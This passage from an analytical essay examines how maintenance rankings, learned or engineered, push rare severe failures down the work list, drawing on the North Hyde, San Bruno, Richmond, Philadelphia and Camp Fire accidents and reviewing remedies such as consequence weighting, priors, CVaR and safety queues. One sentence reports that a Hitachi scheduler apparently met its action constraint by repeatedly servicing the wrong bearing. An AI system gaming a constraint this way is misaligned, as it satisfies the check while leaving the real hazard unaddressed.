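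In 2023, National Grid also lengthened the interval for basic maintenance from four years to five, and for major maintenance from eleven years to fifteen. The due date for SGT3's basic maintenance moved from March 2023 to March 2024, and for its major maintenance from March 2024 to April 2028. Under the old rules, SGT3 would have been overdue for both when it caught fire. SGT1's major maintenance was already overdue in 2023, and the change meant it no longer counted as overdue even though the work had not been done. The new intervals may be sensible, but a due date protects a low-ranked job only if the operator does not postpone it.

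The delay to basic maintenance was recorded as a postponement, unlike the delay to the bushing replacement. From December 2022, National Grid required two extra surveys of SGT3 every three months, one with a thermal camera and one for radio interference, which can indicate electrical faults. Crews carried them out on schedule. The last surveys, in December 2024, raised no concerns, and the next were due on 23 March 2025, three days after the fire. Neither survey could detect moisture in the bushing, although they might have detected problems it caused. National Grid had chosen them to cover overdue maintenance in general, not a bushing with a known defect.

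National Grid told the review that oil sampling of bushings is not part of basic maintenance and that it plans the two separately. Crews could therefore have finished the basic maintenance on time and left the faulty bushing in place, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that skipping this maintenance caused the fire. NESO makes a weaker claim, that National Grid could have used the outage to take new samples, which might have drawn attention to the old reading.

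### What the end-of-life score left out

Every year, National Grid gives each transformer an end-of-life score, from 0 for a new transformer in perfect condition to about 100 for one that has reached the end of its life. SGT3 scored 12.7 before the fire, which National Grid said was no reason to replace it or take it out of service.

The score doesn't include bushings, because staff can replace them separately. This makes sense if the score is used only to decide when to replace a transformer, since nobody would scrap a sound transformer over one faulty bushing. But Ofgem appears to see a broader use for the score, as its engineering director, Bingham (2026), describes it in *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* as a metric for prioritising maintenance as well as replacement. For maintenance, leaving out bushings is a serious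 gap, because a transformer can fail when any one of its vital parts does.

Suppose a transformer's core and windings have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, and a damp bushing has a 1 in 50 chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (0.999 × 0.98) ≈ 2.1%

A score that covers only the core and windings would be correct for those parts but would understate the transformer's risk by a factor of about 21. In the earlier example of a seal and a vessel, a 33-fold error reversed the order of the two jobs.

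No learned model produced SGT3's score. After the fire, National Grid commissioned the engineering consultancy DNV, at Ofgem's request, to audit 20 substations. *DNV Independent Asset Audit* (Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers assign the main parts of a transformer's score using written guidance that Ofgem has approved. The auditors worked out scores themselves, and National Grid's agreed with them except for one circuit breaker that National Grid had deliberately scored as an exception. SGT3's low score was therefore probably a correct result of a method that ignored the part that failed, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't have found the problem.

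National Grid used another set of criteria to decide where to install continuous monitoring, which might have detected arcing in the bushing before the fire. Ofgem had allowed it £18.65 million, plus indirect costs, for advanced monitoring in response to a 2018 funding request. The company chose sites using factors such as the number of similar assets, their age and their past performance, and decided that North Hyde didn't qualify. NESO doesn't list a transformer's own oil readings among these factors. Past performance was also a poor guide to this kind of failure, because National Grid has 805 transformers and had recorded no fires on such equipment in five years. That record is almost identical to the one in the earlier example of estimating the risk of a failure that has never happened.

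### Risks that nobody added up

Transformers SGT1 and SGT3 were too close together to fit a fire barrier between them, so National Grid installed a fire suppression system in 2002. In a 2022 review, the company found that the system didn't work. According to a fire risk assessment in July 2024, a fire on any of the three transformers "would not be suitably suppressed". The assessment led to a high-priority action to service the pump, but that action was still open when SGT3 caught fire eight months later. National Grid planned to repair or replace the system by October 2025.

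NESO couldn't establish what difference a working system would have made. National Grid says such systems are the least effective way to limit a transformer fire, and London Fire Brigade thinks the initial failure probably damaged this one anyway. The delay still shows that work labelled high-priority can go undone.

National Grid managed the broken fire protection and the postponed maintenance through separate processes, and had no assessment that combined the risks at one site. If postponing maintenance doubles the chance that a transformer catches fire, and losing the suppression system triples the chance that a fire disables its neighbour, the loss of both transformers becomes six times as likely. Two planners who each looked at one of these problems would see only a doubling or a tripling. A ranking that scores each job separately also misses the combined risk, whether an engineer or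 a model produces the scores.

NESO, National Grid and the local distribution company all told the review that they hadn't known what losing one supply point would do to Heathrow. Grid companies aren't generally told which of their customers are critical national infrastructure. Heathrow's managers knew that such a loss would stop the airport's operations, and that reconfiguring its internal network would take 10 to 12 hours. They considered the loss unlikely because they expected the wider grid to be reliable.

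Neither National Grid nor Heathrow could have calculated the expected loss alone, because National Grid had the evidence about the probability of failure and Heathrow had the evidence about its consequences. If National Grid had estimated the consequences from the number of customers, it might have counted Heathrow's supply point as one among more than 70,000.

### A maintenance target the company met

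National Grid's policy is to keep at least 85% of assets within their normal maintenance cycle. The other 15% may fall outside it if staff assess the risk and take any extra precautions needed. In May 2025, 697 of the 805 transformers (87%) were within the cycle, so the company met its target. The target allowed about 120 transformers to be outside the cycle, and it counted one with a dangerous bushing the same as one in excellent condition.

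The DNV audit found a similar problem with overall completion rates. Its figures for work completed within the required interval varied widely by type of job:

| Type of work | Completed on time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, intermediate and major maintenance | 592 of 593 | 99.8% |
| Oil sampling from the main tank | 2,916 of 3,108 | 93.8% |
| Oil sampling from bushings | 67 of 92 | 72.8% |

The combined on-time rate for these three types of work is 94.3%. It would still have been 92.5% if crews had taken none of the bushing samples on time, because bushing samples make up so little of the total. Cliteur and colleagues regard the lower rate for bushings as expected, because crews have to switch the transformer off to take the sample, but this reason for the delay does not reduce the risk.

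The auditors counted deferrals separately, so a postponed job like SGT3's basic maintenance would probably not have lowered the 99.8% figure. They found that National Grid had deferred 10.8% of all required work orders, within its limit of 15%, most of them because crews couldn't get an outage.

The audit's most important finding for quiet deferral is that National Grid sets no due dates for work that follows from a defect or a bad reading. Routine jobs have due dates, but engineers give these condition-based jobs a priority instead. The auditors therefore couldn't check whether crews completed them on time, although they note that other network companies work the same way. Without a due date, an operator can't tell when the repair of a known fault, such as replacing a damp bushing, is late.

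At National Grid, software reads inspection results and automatically creates some condition-based work orders. The auditors also found that inspectors' descriptions of visible condition were less accurate than their measurements, because staff wanted to avoid creating duplicate jobs. The auditors considered the risk low, but a model trained on these inspections could treat an asset with a known, unrepaired defect as sound.

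The audit was favourable overall. It found that National Grid follows good practice, and no cases where human error in manual processes had led staff to miss necessary work. The auditors sensibly looked for such cases among the assets whose health indicators showed the highest risk, but SGT3's end-of-life score was close to the healthy end of the scale, so a search guided by that score would probably have missed it. The site visits wouldn't have helped either, because they were visual inspections and Doble found the signs of moisture only after taking the bushing apart.

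### The response, and Ofgem's investigation

In March 2026, Bingham asked National Grid to improve five areas. The requests included a clearer process for escalating deferred maintenance, indicators to track it, target dates for repairing defects, and a detailed study of why crews postpone bushing samples. Bingham also asked the company to remove any ambiguity from its guidance on bushings, which suggests that unclear instructions may have contributed to the problem.

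National Grid (2026) replied two days later with deadlines that ran to the end of the year, and said it had already updated the guidance. It is also introducing a new asset management system, due to start in 2026, that can use "advanced analytics" and data from connected sensors. The letter doesn't mention a learned ranking, but an operator could add one to this kind of system. If the designers trained a model to reproduce the existing end-of-life scores, its scores wouldn't account for bushings either.

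Ofgem opened an enforcement investigation on 2 July 2025, after NESO's report established that a preventable technical fault had caused the North Hyde fire (Ofgem, 2025). Ofgem is examining whether National Grid met its legal duty to maintain an efficient, coordinated and economical network, and whether it had the resources that its licence requires. In *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations* (2025), Ofgem stresses that opening a case doesn't imply a finding against the company. The case was still open on 10 March 2026, with no published outcome. The next day, National Grid agreed to pay £20 million over failures at a different substation, Harker in Cumbria (Ofgem, 2026). That payment was not a penalty for North Hyde.

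### San Bruno: a formula that gave the pipe itself 10%

On 9 September 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline ruptured under a residential street in San Bruno, California. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found, in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), that the rupture began at a defective lengthwise weld in a section of pipe installed in 1956.

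PG&E ranked its pipelines with a formula that multiplied the likelihood of failure by the consequences. The likelihood was a weighted sum of four threats: damage by third parties, such as diggers (45%), external corrosion (25%), ground movement (20%), and design and materials (10%). Engineers chose these weights, so this was not a learned model.

If each threat is scored from 0 to 100, a pipe with the worst possible weld and no other problems gets 0.10 × 100 = 10. A pipe whose only problem is a middling chance of damage by diggers gets 0.45 × 50 = 22.5, so it ranks higher even if the first pipe is about to burst. In a weighted sum, low scores for three threats can offset a very high score for the fourth, although any one threat can make a pipe fail. Leaving bushings out of a transformer's score is the extreme case, because it gives them a weight of zero.

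Better weights would not have been enough, because PG&E's records described the ruptured section as seamless pipe when it had the seam that failed. The Board also found that PG&E's risk assessment left out seam cracks the company had previously identified. PG&E then inspected the line with a method that was designed to find external corrosion and couldn't detect defective seams. More inspections of that kind would have added reassuring results to the records without testing for seam defects.

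The San Bruno failure was therefore mainly due to a wrong estimate of likelihood. PG&E's formula included the consequences of failure, but it estimated likelihood from false records and gave the relevant threat a low weight. A model trained on those records would have had no evidence that the weld was defective.

### Richmond and Philadelphia: sections that nobody measured

The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated two refinery accidents. Each happened because one piece of pipe corroded much faster than the pieces that inspectors measured.

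At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, a pipe carrying hot oil ruptured on 6 August 2012. A cloud of vapour engulfed 19 workers and then ignited. All 19 escaped, but about 15,000 people in the surrounding area sought medical treatment. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) explains that sulphur compounds in the oil had thinned the pipe's carbon steel, which corrodes faster in these conditions when it contains little silicon. Chevron regularly measured the pipe's thickness at fixed points, but none of them was on the low-silicon section that failed.

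At the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, a pipe elbow ruptured on 21 June 2019 in a unit that used highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The explosions that followed threw a large piece of a vessel across the Schuylkill River, and the refinery never reopened. In its 2022 report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board traced the rupture to the elbow's steel, which had a high nickel and copper content and corroded faster than the surrounding pipe. Inspectors had measured the thickness of nearby sections but not of this elbow.

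In both cases, inspection and repair priorities depended on wall thickness at selected points and left out differences in the steel between those points. Even if all the measurements were accurate, they could have missed the most dangerous corrosion. Suppose a line has 50 sections, one of which is corroding quickly, and inspectors measure ten. If they chose the ten without knowing about the steel, there is an 80% chance that they missed the dangerous section. That chance is still 80% after a decade if they measure the same ten every year, whereas measuring a different ten each year would cover the whole line in five years.

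Repeated measurements at fixed points are useful because they show how fast the metal is thinning there. But a model trained on those measurements would have the selective-labels problem described earlier.

In the ten years before the Richmond fire, Chevron employees who understood this type of corrosion made at least six recommendations to inspect the line more thoroughly or replace it with better steel. Managers did not carry them out. A model that ranked the pipe first would have added another recommendation, and there is no strong reason to think managers would have treated it differently.

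### The Camp Fire: a hook that wore through

The 2018 Camp Fire began when a worn metal hook broke on a PG&E transmission tower and released the equipment that held up a live wire. The hook had been in place for almost a century. In 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, and the Butte County District Attorney published the evidence in *The Camp Fire Public Report*.

PG&E had regularly patrolled the line from the air and the ground. But wear at the point where a hook hangs from its support is hard to see from a distance, and safety staff at the state regulator found that nobody had climbed this tower to inspect it since at least 2001. Because nobody had measured the wear, PG&E couldn't account for it when deciding which equipment on the line to replace first.

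The fire is not evidence for or against the machine-learned rankings discussed above. PG&E adopted them after the fire, and they cover distribution lines, like the one that started the Dixie Fire, not high-voltage transmission lines like the one that started this fire.

### How far accident reports can be trusted on this question

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators who know which bushing failed can find its oil sample and follow it forwards, but staff at the time had to pick that sample out of thousands without knowing what would happen. Hindsight is a fairly weak objection in the case of the 2018 reading, because National Grid's own guidance already put the reading in the most serious category and specified what to do. It is a stronger objection for the 2021 outage, because nobody outside the company can judge whether planners made a poor choice or an unlucky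 one without a list of the "higher risk works" that took the outage's place.

Accident reports also do not show how many deferrals did no harm. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's transformers were outside their normal maintenance cycle, yet before the North Hyde fire the network had gone at least five years without a transformer fire. Nearly all the maintenance postponed in that time was therefore not followed by a fire. Many of those postponements may have been a sound use of limited crews and outages.

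An invented example shows why the missing count matters. Suppose a company has 800 transformers, and 40 have a serious warning that nobody has dealt with. Each of the 40 has a 1 in 100 chance of catching fire in a year, and each of the other 760 has a 1 in 20,000 chance. The company can expect 0.4 fires a year in the first group and 0.038 in the second, so investigators would find that an ignored warning had preceded about 91% of fires.

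If every one of these probabilities were 100 times lower, investigators would still find an ignored warning behind 91% of fires, and the accident reports would look the same. But if a fire costs £100 million, the expected loss from each transformer with a warning would fall from £1 million a year to £10,000. At £1 million a year, the repair should be near the top of almost any list, while at £10,000 it might reasonably wait.

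To tell the two apart, an operator has to count the warnings that did not end in an accident. National Grid has started checking all its recorded oil samples to make sure staff took the right action. The number of other category 1 readings that nobody followed up and the current condition of those bushings would be better evidence for a ranking than the fire.

Investigators also choose which accidents to examine in depth, and they tend to choose the largest. They have no accident to investigate when a good ranking led to a timely repair, or when an experienced planner overruled a bad ranking in time. The five cases therefore can't show how often rankings fail, or whether learned models would fail more or less often than the methods they replace.

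A better order of work would have helped with only parts of these accidents. If the work had been better ordered, SGT3's 2021 outage might have gone ahead, giving crews a chance to take new samples. At San Bruno, PG&E first needed correct records, and at Philadelphia someone first needed to measure the elbow. At Richmond, employees had already identified the pipe, and managers needed to act on what they were told. National Grid had rated its broken fire suppression as high priority but had not repaired it when SGT3 caught fire.

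## How to train a ranking that keeps rare severe failures in view

When the ranking itself pushes a dangerous job down the list, an operator can change the model's training data, its training method, or how planners turn its output into a schedule. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from robots, disk drives and software tasks, because hazardous plants have too few severe failures to test the remedies there.

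### Weighting errors by consequence

Training a model means adjusting it until its total error on past records, called the loss, is as small as possible. Normally every record counts the same. Consequence weighting multiplies each record's error by a weight that grows with the cost of the failure:

total loss = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 + λ × costᵢ

The setting λ controls how much severity matters, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) tested this formula on 2,000 simulated robot journeys. It used severity scores of 1 for straying off course, 5 for passing within 0.8 metres of an obstacle, and 25 for a collision. With λ = 2, these events got weights of 3, 11 and 51.

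The weights raised the share of severe events that logistic regression caught from 85.1% to 98.5%, but they also raised false alarms from 14.3% to 33.3% of safe cases. The model's AUC for failures of any kind fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.934. XGBoost already caught 99.8% of severe events without the weights, so they could barely raise that share.

Much of that improvement may come from raising alarms more often. Lowering the alarm threshold alone caught 91.8% of severe events, with false alarms at 23.7%. A robot can respond to extra alarms by slowing down, but a crew with time for 500 inspections will do the top 500 whatever their scores. Weighting helps such a crew only if it moves severe failures ahead of mild ones, and Ferzana's results are weaker evidence for that.

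Large weights on a few examples also make the model unstable. Suppose a company's records contain 200 seal failures, each with a weight of 1, and one vessel failure with a weight of 10,000 to match its cost. The vessel then carries 98% of the weight of all the failures. A standard measure of how much information weighted data contain is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 10,200² ÷ 100,000,200 ≈ 1.04

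Weighting failures by severity reduces the effective sample size of the 201 failures to about 1, because the single vessel failure dominates. If that vessel happened to stand outdoors, the model may learn that outdoor equipment is dangerous. Capping the weight at 100 raises the effective sample size to about 9, but the vessel's failure then counts as only 100 times as bad as a seal's. If no vessel has failed yet, the data contain no vessel failure to weight.

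Like rebalancing, weighting distorts probabilities. If every failure of one kind has a weight of 51, a well-fitted model overstates the odds of that failure by a factor of about 51, so it predicts 4.9% when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. A planner who multiplies that figure by the cost of the failure counts severity twice.

An alternative is to train the model normally and bring in costs only when deciding what to do. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) cites earlier research that recommends this. *From Data to Decision* (2025), a study of failures in optical networks, gives the usual rule, which is to act when the probability of failure exceeds

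cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed failure)

*A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) puts the cost of a missed failure at 50 times that of a false alarm. At that ratio, maintenance would be worth doing when the probability of failure is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. For a £2,000 survey that could prevent a £200 million vessel failure, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Setting the threshold from costs is sound, but few models can distinguish a probability of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million.

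Weights can also stop working in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the effect of weights fades as training continues if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Once the error on a severe failure is close to zero, multiplying it by 51 still gives almost zero. Some standard training techniques restored part of the effect, but there was no clear guide to how strongly to apply them. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

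### When a lower weighted loss doesn't help the gravest cases

A weighted objective can improve while the most serious cases do slightly worse. The clearest example is about computing power. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, studied how to share a limited amount of it among 300 software-repair tasks. They graded the consequence of a wrong answer as 0, 1 or 2, with 2 for errors such as corrupted data or a security hole, and used the grade as the weight. Then they gave a quarter of the tasks to strong AI systems and the rest to weak ones, and tried to minimise

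Σ weight × (1 − chance of a correct answer)

If every upgrade costs the same, it is best to upgrade the tasks with the highest weight × gain, where gain is how much the stronger system raises the chance of success.

| How the researchers chose tasks to upgrade | Weighted loss | Success on the gravest tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 231.20 | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Predicted consequence | 209.75 | 51.1% | 18.4% |
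| Predicted consequence × gain | 186.00 | 50.6% | 27.4% |
| Reference consequence | 205.75 | 58.5% | 18.7% |
| Reference consequence × gain | 179.75 | 55.1% | 27.8% |

A language model predicted the grades from the problem report alone, and one that also saw the correct fix produced the reference grades. With either set of grades, including the gain in the score cut the weighted loss by more than 10% but slightly lowered success on the most severe tasks. The score multiplies grade by gain, so a grade 1 task with a gain of 0.6 (score 0.6) gets the upgrade before a grade 2 task with a gain of 0.25 (score 0.5).

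The drop was small. With only 44 of the gravest tasks, half a percentage point is about a fifth of a task, and 3.4 points is about one and a half tasks. The rules that use the gain also needed to know how each system had performed, which nobody knows in advance. The trade is the same as in the earlier ranking by risk removed per pound, and it is reasonable if a grave error is only twice as bad as a medium one. With a weight of 10 for grave errors, the grave task in the example would score 2.5 and easily rank first. A company that adopts a weighted objective has to defend the ratio between its weights, because the total loss can fall under either weighting.

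### Separate models and prior knowledge

Giving each failure mode its own model, as PG&E does for 23 kinds of outage, avoids the single-label problem described earlier. But a model for a rare failure mode has almost no failures to learn from, so its estimate has to start from a prior based on other knowledge.

For failure rates, a convenient prior works like imaginary experience of *a* failures in *b* years. After real experience, the estimate becomes

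(a + failures observed) ÷ (b + years observed)

Suppose an operator has watched 50 thin-walled vessels for four years (200 vessel-years) without a failure. A calculation from wall thickness and pressure gives a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the engineers trust it as much as 1,000 vessel-years of experience, so a = 1 and b = 1,000. The updated rate is 1 ÷ 1,200, or 8.3 in 10,000 a year.

The table compares this prior with those of two experts who both think the rate is 1 in 100,000. The confident expert's prior carries as much weight as 100,000 vessel-years of data (a = 1), and the unsure expert's as much as 1,000 (a = 0.01). Each figure in the table is the expected yearly loss from a £200 million failure, which can be compared with the pump seal's £6,000.

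| Prior | Before any data | After 200 vessel-years without a failure | If one vessel had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-thickness calculation | £200,000 | £167,000 | £333,000 |
| Confident expert | £2,000 | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Unsure expert | £2,000 | £1,700 | £168,000 |

With the physical calculation, the vessel stays far ahead of the seal and would drop below it only after more than 32,000 vessel-years without a failure. With the confident expert's prior, the vessel ranks behind the seal even after a vessel has burst. The two experts start with the same estimate, so an operator who asks only for a best guess would not learn which prior an expert holds.

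Nuclear regulators have used expert priors for decades. In 2008, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published estimates of how often reactor pipes and other parts would break badly enough to lose coolant. A panel of experts made the estimates for different break sizes and plant ages, drawing partly on operating experience and fracture mechanics. Where a clean record is too short to show that a catastrophic failure is rare, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) suggests using strong prior evidence together with a tested breakdown of the failure into smaller steps.

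### Borrowing from similar equipment

Partial pooling builds the prior from fleet data. It assumes that each type of equipment has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution common to all types. The estimated rate for a type with a long record stays close to that type's own data, while the estimate for a type with a short record stays near the average for similar equipment. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) uses this approach to share data between ship compartments.

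*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) provides a much larger test, covering 504,624 disk drives of 99 models, with 31,881 failures. Among the well-observed models, the worst had a failure rate about 95 times that of the best, after adjusting for age. Accounting for differences between models improved forecasts more than choosing a better lifetime curve did.

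Pooling was much less accurate for drive models with no history of their own. Over nine test years it predicted 769 failures for these models, but only 126 happened. Two Seagate models caused most of the error in 2020, with 587 failures predicted and 43 observed. The full range of plausible failure rates performed better than any single figure, so a planner who uses only the average from a pooled prior loses the most useful information in it.

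Even predicted ranges for failure counts can be too narrow. When Amer and Long did not account for good and bad years that affect many drives at once, ranges meant to contain 95% of yearly failure counts contained only 44%. Accounting for those years raised this to 92%. Rare severe failures provide too few events for anyone to check their ranges this way.

A related method trains a fault detector on some machines and transfers it to others that have no recorded faults. In *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026), the proposed detector had a lower expected cost than the strongest rival only if a false alarm cost more than about half as much as missing a faulty period. When the fault is severe, a false alarm costs far less than half as much as a miss, so the rival would be the better choice.

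### Training on precursors and near misses

Precursors, the warning events that come before a failure, are more common than the failure itself, so a model can learn them from fewer years of data. Disk drives report warnings such as read errors, and using these raised Amer and Long's one-year AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. Part of the gain may be circular, because the records count a drive as failed if the operator removed it because it seemed likely to fail, and warnings may have prompted some of those removals.

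What matters for safety is how often a precursor turns into the severe failure. Take two pipelines:

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks a year | 20 | 2 |
| Chance that a leak becomes a rupture | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected ruptures a year | 0.002 | 0.02 |

A model trained on leaks ranks pipeline A above pipeline B, although B is ten times as likely to rupture. It would make the same error even with perfect leak data. Some failure modes, such as sudden brittle cracking, may produce no leak, and the model would score those pipes as safe.

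Ferzana's simulations show that near misses and accidents can be only loosely connected. In the main simulation, the robot was too close to an obstacle 2.1% of the time but never hit one in 2,000 journeys. When Ferzana weakened the obstacle avoidance in a further 600 journeys, the near-miss rate rose to 3.9%, and 108 journeys (18%) ended in a collision. An operator who watched only the near-miss rate would have badly underestimated the change.

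Estimating the two steps separately, as PG&E's current model does with outages and ignitions, reduces this problem. The chance that a precursor leads to a severe failure must still be estimated from very few cases, or from physics and expert judgement, but the estimate is explicit, so engineers can challenge it. Training a model on precursors alone implicitly treats that chance as the same everywhere.

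### Ranking by the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the average loss with the average over the worst outcomes. Let VaR at level β be the loss that has a probability β of being exceeded. In terms of losses, the definition that Luo and Delage (2026) give in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* becomes

CVaR at level α = (1 ÷ α) × the integral of VaR at level β, for β from 0 to α

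Conditional value at risk at α = 1% is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. Suppose a gearbox has a 20% chance of failing in a year, at a cost of £100,000, and a storage tank has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, at a cost of £20 million.

| | Gearbox | Tank |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | £20,000 | £10,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 20% of years | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | £100,000 | £1,000,000 |

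In the worst 1% of years, the gearbox always fails, so its average loss is £100,000. The tank fails in only one in 20 of its worst 1% of years, so its average loss is £20 million ÷ 20 = £1 million. This reverses the order, but only when α is below 10%. Someone has to choose α by judging how much the company fears a bad year.

CVaR does little to correct a wrong probability. If the model puts the tank's chance of failure more than ten times too low, the tank's CVaR drops below £100,000 and the gearbox ranks first again. Planners should also apply CVaR to the company's total loss and calculate how much each job reduces it. The worst years for different assets don't usually coincide, so adding their separate CVaRs overstates the total.

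Estimating CVaR takes many samples. The true figure here is £1 million, but no single run of 1,000 simulated years can produce it. The worst 1% of such a run is ten years. There is a 61% chance that the tank never fails, which gives an estimate of zero. One failure gives £20 million ÷ 10 = £2 million, and two give £4 million.

The shortage is worse for a learned scheduler, which has to improve its policy from those few samples. The standard method learns only from the worst runs. *Return Capping* (2025) points out that when α is 5%, this method discards the other 95% of runs. Luo and Delage describe a further problem called blindness to success. If a timely repair prevents a tank failure, that run is no longer among the worst, so the scheduler learns nothing from it. Learning can also stop completely if all the worst runs have the same loss, because the scheduler can't tell which of them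 was better.

Researchers have found partial solutions. *Return Capping* keeps every run but limits how much credit a good one can earn. Luo and Delage add a second objective that uses all the runs, and their method outperformed earlier ones on test problems where they could check that the policy avoided risk. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) directs more simulation to the steps that most affect the worst outcomes. This helps measure an existing policy, provided researchers can simulate its steps separately. All three methods make better use of a simulator, but none can add a failure mode that the simulator lacks.

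### Fitting a curve to extreme losses

Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the large losses on record and extend it to larger ones. Analysts usually pick a threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above it:

P(loss > u + x, given loss > u) = (1 + ξx ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. Suppose a company has 25 losses above £1 million, and the best fit is σ = £1 million and ξ = 0.5. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ) ÷ √25 = 0.3, so values from 0.2 to 0.8 are plausible.

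| ξ | Chance that a loss above £1 million exceeds £100 million |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,550 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 240 |

The estimate varies by a factor of about 16,000 on the same data. Even so wide a range is better than assuming that no loss can exceed the largest past one, and a planner who sees the whole range knows how uncertain the estimate is. But a curve fitted to seal leaks can't predict vessel ruptures, because they come from a different process.

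### Keeping safety-critical work out of the trade-off

Operators can also take some jobs out of the ranking. They can add a hard constraint that the schedule must include these jobs by a set date, even if other work has to wait. Some due dates are legally binding, as with British pressure equipment. Operators can also reserve crew time for safety-critical jobs in a separate queue and have the model rank only the rest.

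These rules protect a job from a bad probability estimate only if the job is assigned to the protected group by the consequence of failure alone, as in Nowlan and Heap's consequence classes. If a model instead selects critical jobs by probability times cost, a probability that is 100 times too low will keep the vessel out of the safety queue as well as off the top of the ordinary list.

A constraint should specify which job must be done. The Hitachi scheduler appears to have satisfied its action mask by repeatedly servicing the wrong bearing.

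Sometimes no schedule can satisfy a constraint, such as when 25 critical jobs are due this month and crews can do only 20. Someone then has to find more people, restrict use of the equipment or sign a postponement. This is awkward for managers, but it creates a record of the decision instead of letting work be deferred unnoticed.

Reserving slots makes the schedule less flexible. If five reserved slots go unused in a month, and each could have been used to renew a seal with an expected yearly loss of £6,000, the company gives up £30,000 of risk reduction. It can avoid most of that loss by returning unused slots to the ordinary list before the month ends.

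### If everything gets labelled critical

The main objection to a separate queue is that people will learn to overuse it. An engineer who wants a job done soon will call it critical, and a cautious model may also label too many jobs critical. In Ferzana's simulation with collisions, the most cautious version caught 98.4% of collision cases but also raised an alarm in 79.9% of safe ones. Ferzana thinks this trade-off is defensible only where a collision would be catastrophic.

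The predictor from He and colleagues found 88.6% of the gravest tasks, but only 46% of the tasks it put in that class belonged there. Suppose a plant gets 100 new jobs a month, 15 of them truly critical, and reserves 20 slots a month for a safety queue. A labeller with the same error rates would send about 29 jobs to that queue each month, 13 of them truly critical, so the queue would grow by about nine jobs a month. After a year, a new critical job would wait more than five months if crews took jobs in order of arrival.

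Supporters of separate queues reply that false labels are easy to remove. An engineer can check 29 job descriptions in a few hours, and the plant can require each one to name the failure mode and the harm it would cause. Crews can also work through the queue in order of estimated risk, although this brings back some dependence on the estimates. Capping the number of critical jobs seems unwise, because a cap would push real ones back into the general list when the plant is in its worst condition.

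Too many labels may also be safer than too few. The predictor from He and colleagues never put any of the 44 most serious tasks in the lowest class. It put the ones it misclassified in the middle.

The best argument for a separate queue is that managers can easily see when it overflows. A shortfall of nine jobs a month appears on their report, whereas in a single ranked list the same nine jobs fall below the cutoff. But somebody still has to respond. The thousands of hours of overdue safety-critical work on Forties Alpha and National Grid's broken fire suppression system were both correctly labeled. Without enough crew time, a separate queue mostly records the overdue work. It seems worthwhile where operators define the class narrowly and give it that time.

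### Raising priority with waiting time

A job can't starve if its priority keeps rising while it waits. Computer scientists call this ageing. In its simplest form,

score = expected loss + r × months waiting

The vessel from the earlier example, with a score of £2,000 and 300 seal jobs ahead of it, never reaches the front of the queue if 100 new £6,000 seal jobs arrive each month and crews can do only 100 jobs a month. If every job's score instead rises by r = £100 for each month it waits, the vessel stays ahead of seal jobs that arrive more than 40 months after it, because (£6,000 − £2,000) ÷ £100 = 40. Crews reach the vessel after 43 months, when they have finished the 300 older seal jobs and 4,000 newer ones. With r = £1,000, the wait falls to seven months.

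A higher r isn't always better, because it brings the list closer to first come, first served. At r = £1,000, a new job worth £10,000 ranks behind a £2,000 job that has waited nine months. Ageing also adds no crew time, so every old job that crews complete delays a newer one. Trivial jobs rise too, so the restroom fan eventually takes a slot from a more useful job.

A limit on waiting time works better if it triggers a review instead of a repair. After a year, for example, someone has to inspect the item, cancel the job or sign off on a further delay. A few old PG&E repair tags had become urgent while they waited, which suggests that age alone can help find jobs whose priority is out of date.

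When engineers know how fast a part deteriorates, they can raise its estimated probability of failure directly. This has a clearer basis than a fixed monthly bonus and doesn't change the fan's position in the ranking. Ageing is more useful as a safeguard for jobs whose estimates may contain unnoticed errors.

### Policies with performance guarantees

Some recent maintenance policies come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Risk or Replace*, Moradi, Drent and colleagues (2026) study parts that wear gradually, each at its own unknown rate. Their policy estimates a part's rate from its sensor readings, calculates a safety margin for that rate, and replaces the part once its wear is within that margin of the failure level.

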